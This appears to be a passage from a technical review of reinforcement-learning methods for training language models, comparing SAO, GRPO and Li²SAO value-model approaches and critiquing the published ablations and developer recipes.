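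Plain VAPO collapsed after about 90 updates, but this is weak evidence about its value model, because the run also lacked the token filter and GRPO without the filter collapsed too. VAPO's scores are surprisingly high, given that SAO in another experiment had reached only 89.8 on AIME and 66.8 on BeyondAIME after 400 updates. If the VAPO scores come from before its collapse, VAPO was learning much faster than SAO until it became unstable.

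The running average is the most useful comparison because it also trains on single attempts, so its data can be just as fresh and its prompts just as varied. It ended slightly below the starting model on AIME and only two points above it on BeyondAIME, so fresh data and more prompts were not enough by themselves. Hou and colleagues conclude that a well-trained value model is necessary.

This claim is too strong, because the running average was a bad baseline. Each prompt comes up only once per pass through the data, so its average lags behind the policy. With 12,800 prompts, for example, each would return every 100 updates, and its last eight rewards would span about 700 updates. If the policy's success rate rose from 0.5 to 0.9 over that time, a baseline still at 0.5 would nearly triple the average squared advantage compared with an up-to-date one. FlashREINFORCE's batch mean doesn't have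 this lag, so comparing against it would have been a fairer test of whether single attempts need a value model.

A second experiment with a running average simulated a service whose users' preferences change. The policy wrote short texts in one of several styles, and a judge gave a reward of 1 only if the text was good and in the currently preferred style. The preferred style changed from cute to melodramatic to classical. SAO recovered faster after each change and reached higher rewards than a version that subtracted the mean of the last 128 rewards.

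Hou and colleagues attribute this to old rewards in the running average. But if each update used 128 responses, as in their main experiments, it would replace the whole window of 128 rewards. Another possible explanation is that the choice of style largely determines the reward. A value model can learn this and give the rest of the text advantages close to zero, whereas with a shared average, training reinforces or suppresses every word. This would be credit assignment, but an easy case, because the value model only has to recognise the style.

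None of these ablations separates the effect of credit assignment from that of noise reduction on the main tasks. A run at λ = 1 would do so. In Wei and colleagues' control tasks, SAO's setting of α = 1.5 did no better than λ = 1. The ablations also don't isolate the effect of freshness, which would require a run that delayed SAO's attempts by as long as they would wait for a group to finish.

### Valuing whole turns

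Hou and colleagues tested how finely to divide credit by comparing token-level SAO with two versions that gave every token in a turn the same advantage. After 400 updates, token-level SAO scored 89.8 on AIME 2025, against 87.3 and 85.8 for the turn-level versions. On BeyondAIME, the scores were 66.8, 62.8 and 60.5. They concluded that finer credit helps both the policy and the value model.

The way they defined a turn's value undermines this conclusion. One version used the prediction at the turn's last token, and the other averaged the predictions over all its tokens. Both subtracted that value from the next turn's value to get the advantage. A prediction at the end of a turn already reflects what the turn contains, so it isn't a valid baseline for that turn's tokens.

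If each line of the die solution is a turn and the value model is exact, the value is 0.05 at the end of the false sum and 0.95 at the end of the correction. The last-token version would give the false sum an advantage of +0.90, which belongs to the correction. Over many attempts, each turn's average advantage would be zero, and the policy would get no learning signal. The policy did improve in practice, presumably because the value model's predictions within an attempt were too flat to cancel all the credit. The experiment provides little evidence about turn-level values measured at the start of each turn, which is the correct place to measure them.

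*Turn-PPO* (2025) brings back PPO's learned value model, with one prediction per turn, to overcome GRPO's limitations in tasks with many turns. An earlier method, ArCHer, combined a turn-level value model with token-level policy updates. A turn-level value model has far fewer situations to tell apart, since an attempt with 20,000 tokens may have only 50 turns. Each turn ends with an action and new information from the environment, so the chance of success is more likely to have changed noticeably between two predictions. In maths experiments by Li, Yan and colleagues, training a value model at a few widely spaced points also made it better at following changes within a response.

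Turn-level values also make the method less sensitive to the choice of λ. At λ = 0.95, the final reward keeps 8% of its weight at the first of 50 turns, but almost none at the first of 20,000 tokens. However, all tokens in a turn share one advantage, so if an agent reasons correctly for 2,000 tokens and then types the wrong file name, training penalizes the whole turn.

### Starting with groups and switching to single attempts

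SAO's value pretraining is hard to reproduce because, as Bai and colleagues at JD.com note, neither the value model nor Z.ai's method for building it is public. They therefore copied the value model from the policy and prepared it with only ten updates before running SAO. They compared SAO with GRPO by training 4-billion-parameter models for 500 updates on maths problems, solved either in plain text or with a Python interpreter.

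For roughly the first 140 updates, the paper's own method, Li²SAO, samples eight responses per prompt and computes the policy's advantages as GRPO does. It also trains a value model during this time, without using it yet. It switches permanently to SAO's single attempts once the value model passes two tests for ten updates in a row, measured on groups that contain both successes and failures. The value model must explain more than 20% of the variance in rewards after each group's mean is subtracted, and it must score the successful response above the failed one in more than 65% of pairs. If it never passes, the method switches after 150 updates.

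The table gives average accuracy on three years of AIME problems.

| Task | Updates | GRPO | SAO without value pretraining | Li²SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100 | 35.1 | 25.2 | 42.5 |
| Plain text | 500 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| With Python | 100 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 52.2 |
| With Python | 500 | 61.8 | 63.2 | 64.6 |

SAO without pretraining fell well behind GRPO at first. It never caught up on plain text, but finished slightly ahead with Python. Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained value model. When policy training began, its explained variance was about −3 on plain text and −5 with Python, far worse than always predicting the average reward. They attribute the later lead with Python to token-level credit, which can separate a good plan from a bad tool call.

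The timing doesn't fully fit the first explanation. On plain text, SAO's training accuracy fell behind only after about 50 updates, when explained variance was already positive. The value model may still have judged individual steps badly, though. As for the second explanation, the final lead with Python was 1.4 points on 90 problems, which is little more than one problem.

Li²SAO's lead over GRPO also has a source other than the value model. Li²SAO was already 7.4 points ahead on plain text at 100 updates, when it was still training its policy on GRPO's advantages and the value model had no influence on the policy. The most likely cause is SAO's token filter, which Li²SAO used and the GRPO run didn't. The filter may also account for much of the lead at the end, as it did in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

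The comparison between Li²SAO and SAO without pretraining is cleaner because both used the filter and ended with single attempts. Starting with groups of attempts raised the score by 5.1 points on plain text and 1.4 with Python. So a group can replace value pretraining while the value model learns, at least on tasks that allow several attempts.

The value model's training in the group phase is unusual. Its target is the response's reward minus the group's mean, so it gains nothing by recognising easy prompts. It also skips tokens that come before a response diverges from those with a different result. Without that skipping, Bai and colleagues show that its ideal prediction is

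$$F^*(s) = \frac{(1-\tfrac{1}{n})\,(V(s)-p)}{1-p^{\,n-1}V(s)-(1-p)^{n-1}(1-V(s))},$$

where $n$ is the group size and $p$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. The denominator is the chance that the group has mixed results, since the method ignores the others. For the die problem with groups of eight, the ideal predictions are 0 at the prompt, −0.20 after the false sum and +0.62 after the correction.

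These predictions rank partial responses to a prompt correctly, but they aren't values, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that correct ranking alone doesn't make them suitable for computing advantages. After the switch, the value model has to learn ordinary values, including each prompt's difficulty, which its earlier training deliberately left out. This did no visible harm. On plain text, Li²SAO's lead over GRPO had grown to 10.4 points by 200 updates, about 60 after the switch.

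### What developers have made public

Z.ai kept this approach for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also published by DeepLearning.AI, describes the training as a scaled-up version of GLM-5.2's, with SAO and with long attempts split into compacted segments. SiliconANGLE also reports that Z.ai built the training on SAO. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes all the improvement over GLM-5.2, including a rise from 81.0 to 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, to post-training. Since both models used SAO, we can't tell from this improvement whether a value model is better than a group of attempts. We can't tell from GLM-5.2's improvement over GLM-5.1 either, because Z.ai changed the architecture and the context length at the same time.

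Some other published recipes, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, used no value model. These two recipes date from 2025, and either company may have changed its method since.

Some developers also get token-level signals from other models. Lambert describes a recipe in which developers first train a specialist model for each domain and then use these as teachers for one final model, and he lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among its users. In this kind of training, called on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and a teacher supplies its own probability for every token. The token's advantage can then be

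$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is positive where the teacher would have chosen the token more often than the student did. Z.ai used this formula in the last stage of training GLM-5, with one response per prompt and no value model. It works only if a teacher already has the skill, so developers still have to choose some form of credit assignment when they train the teachers.
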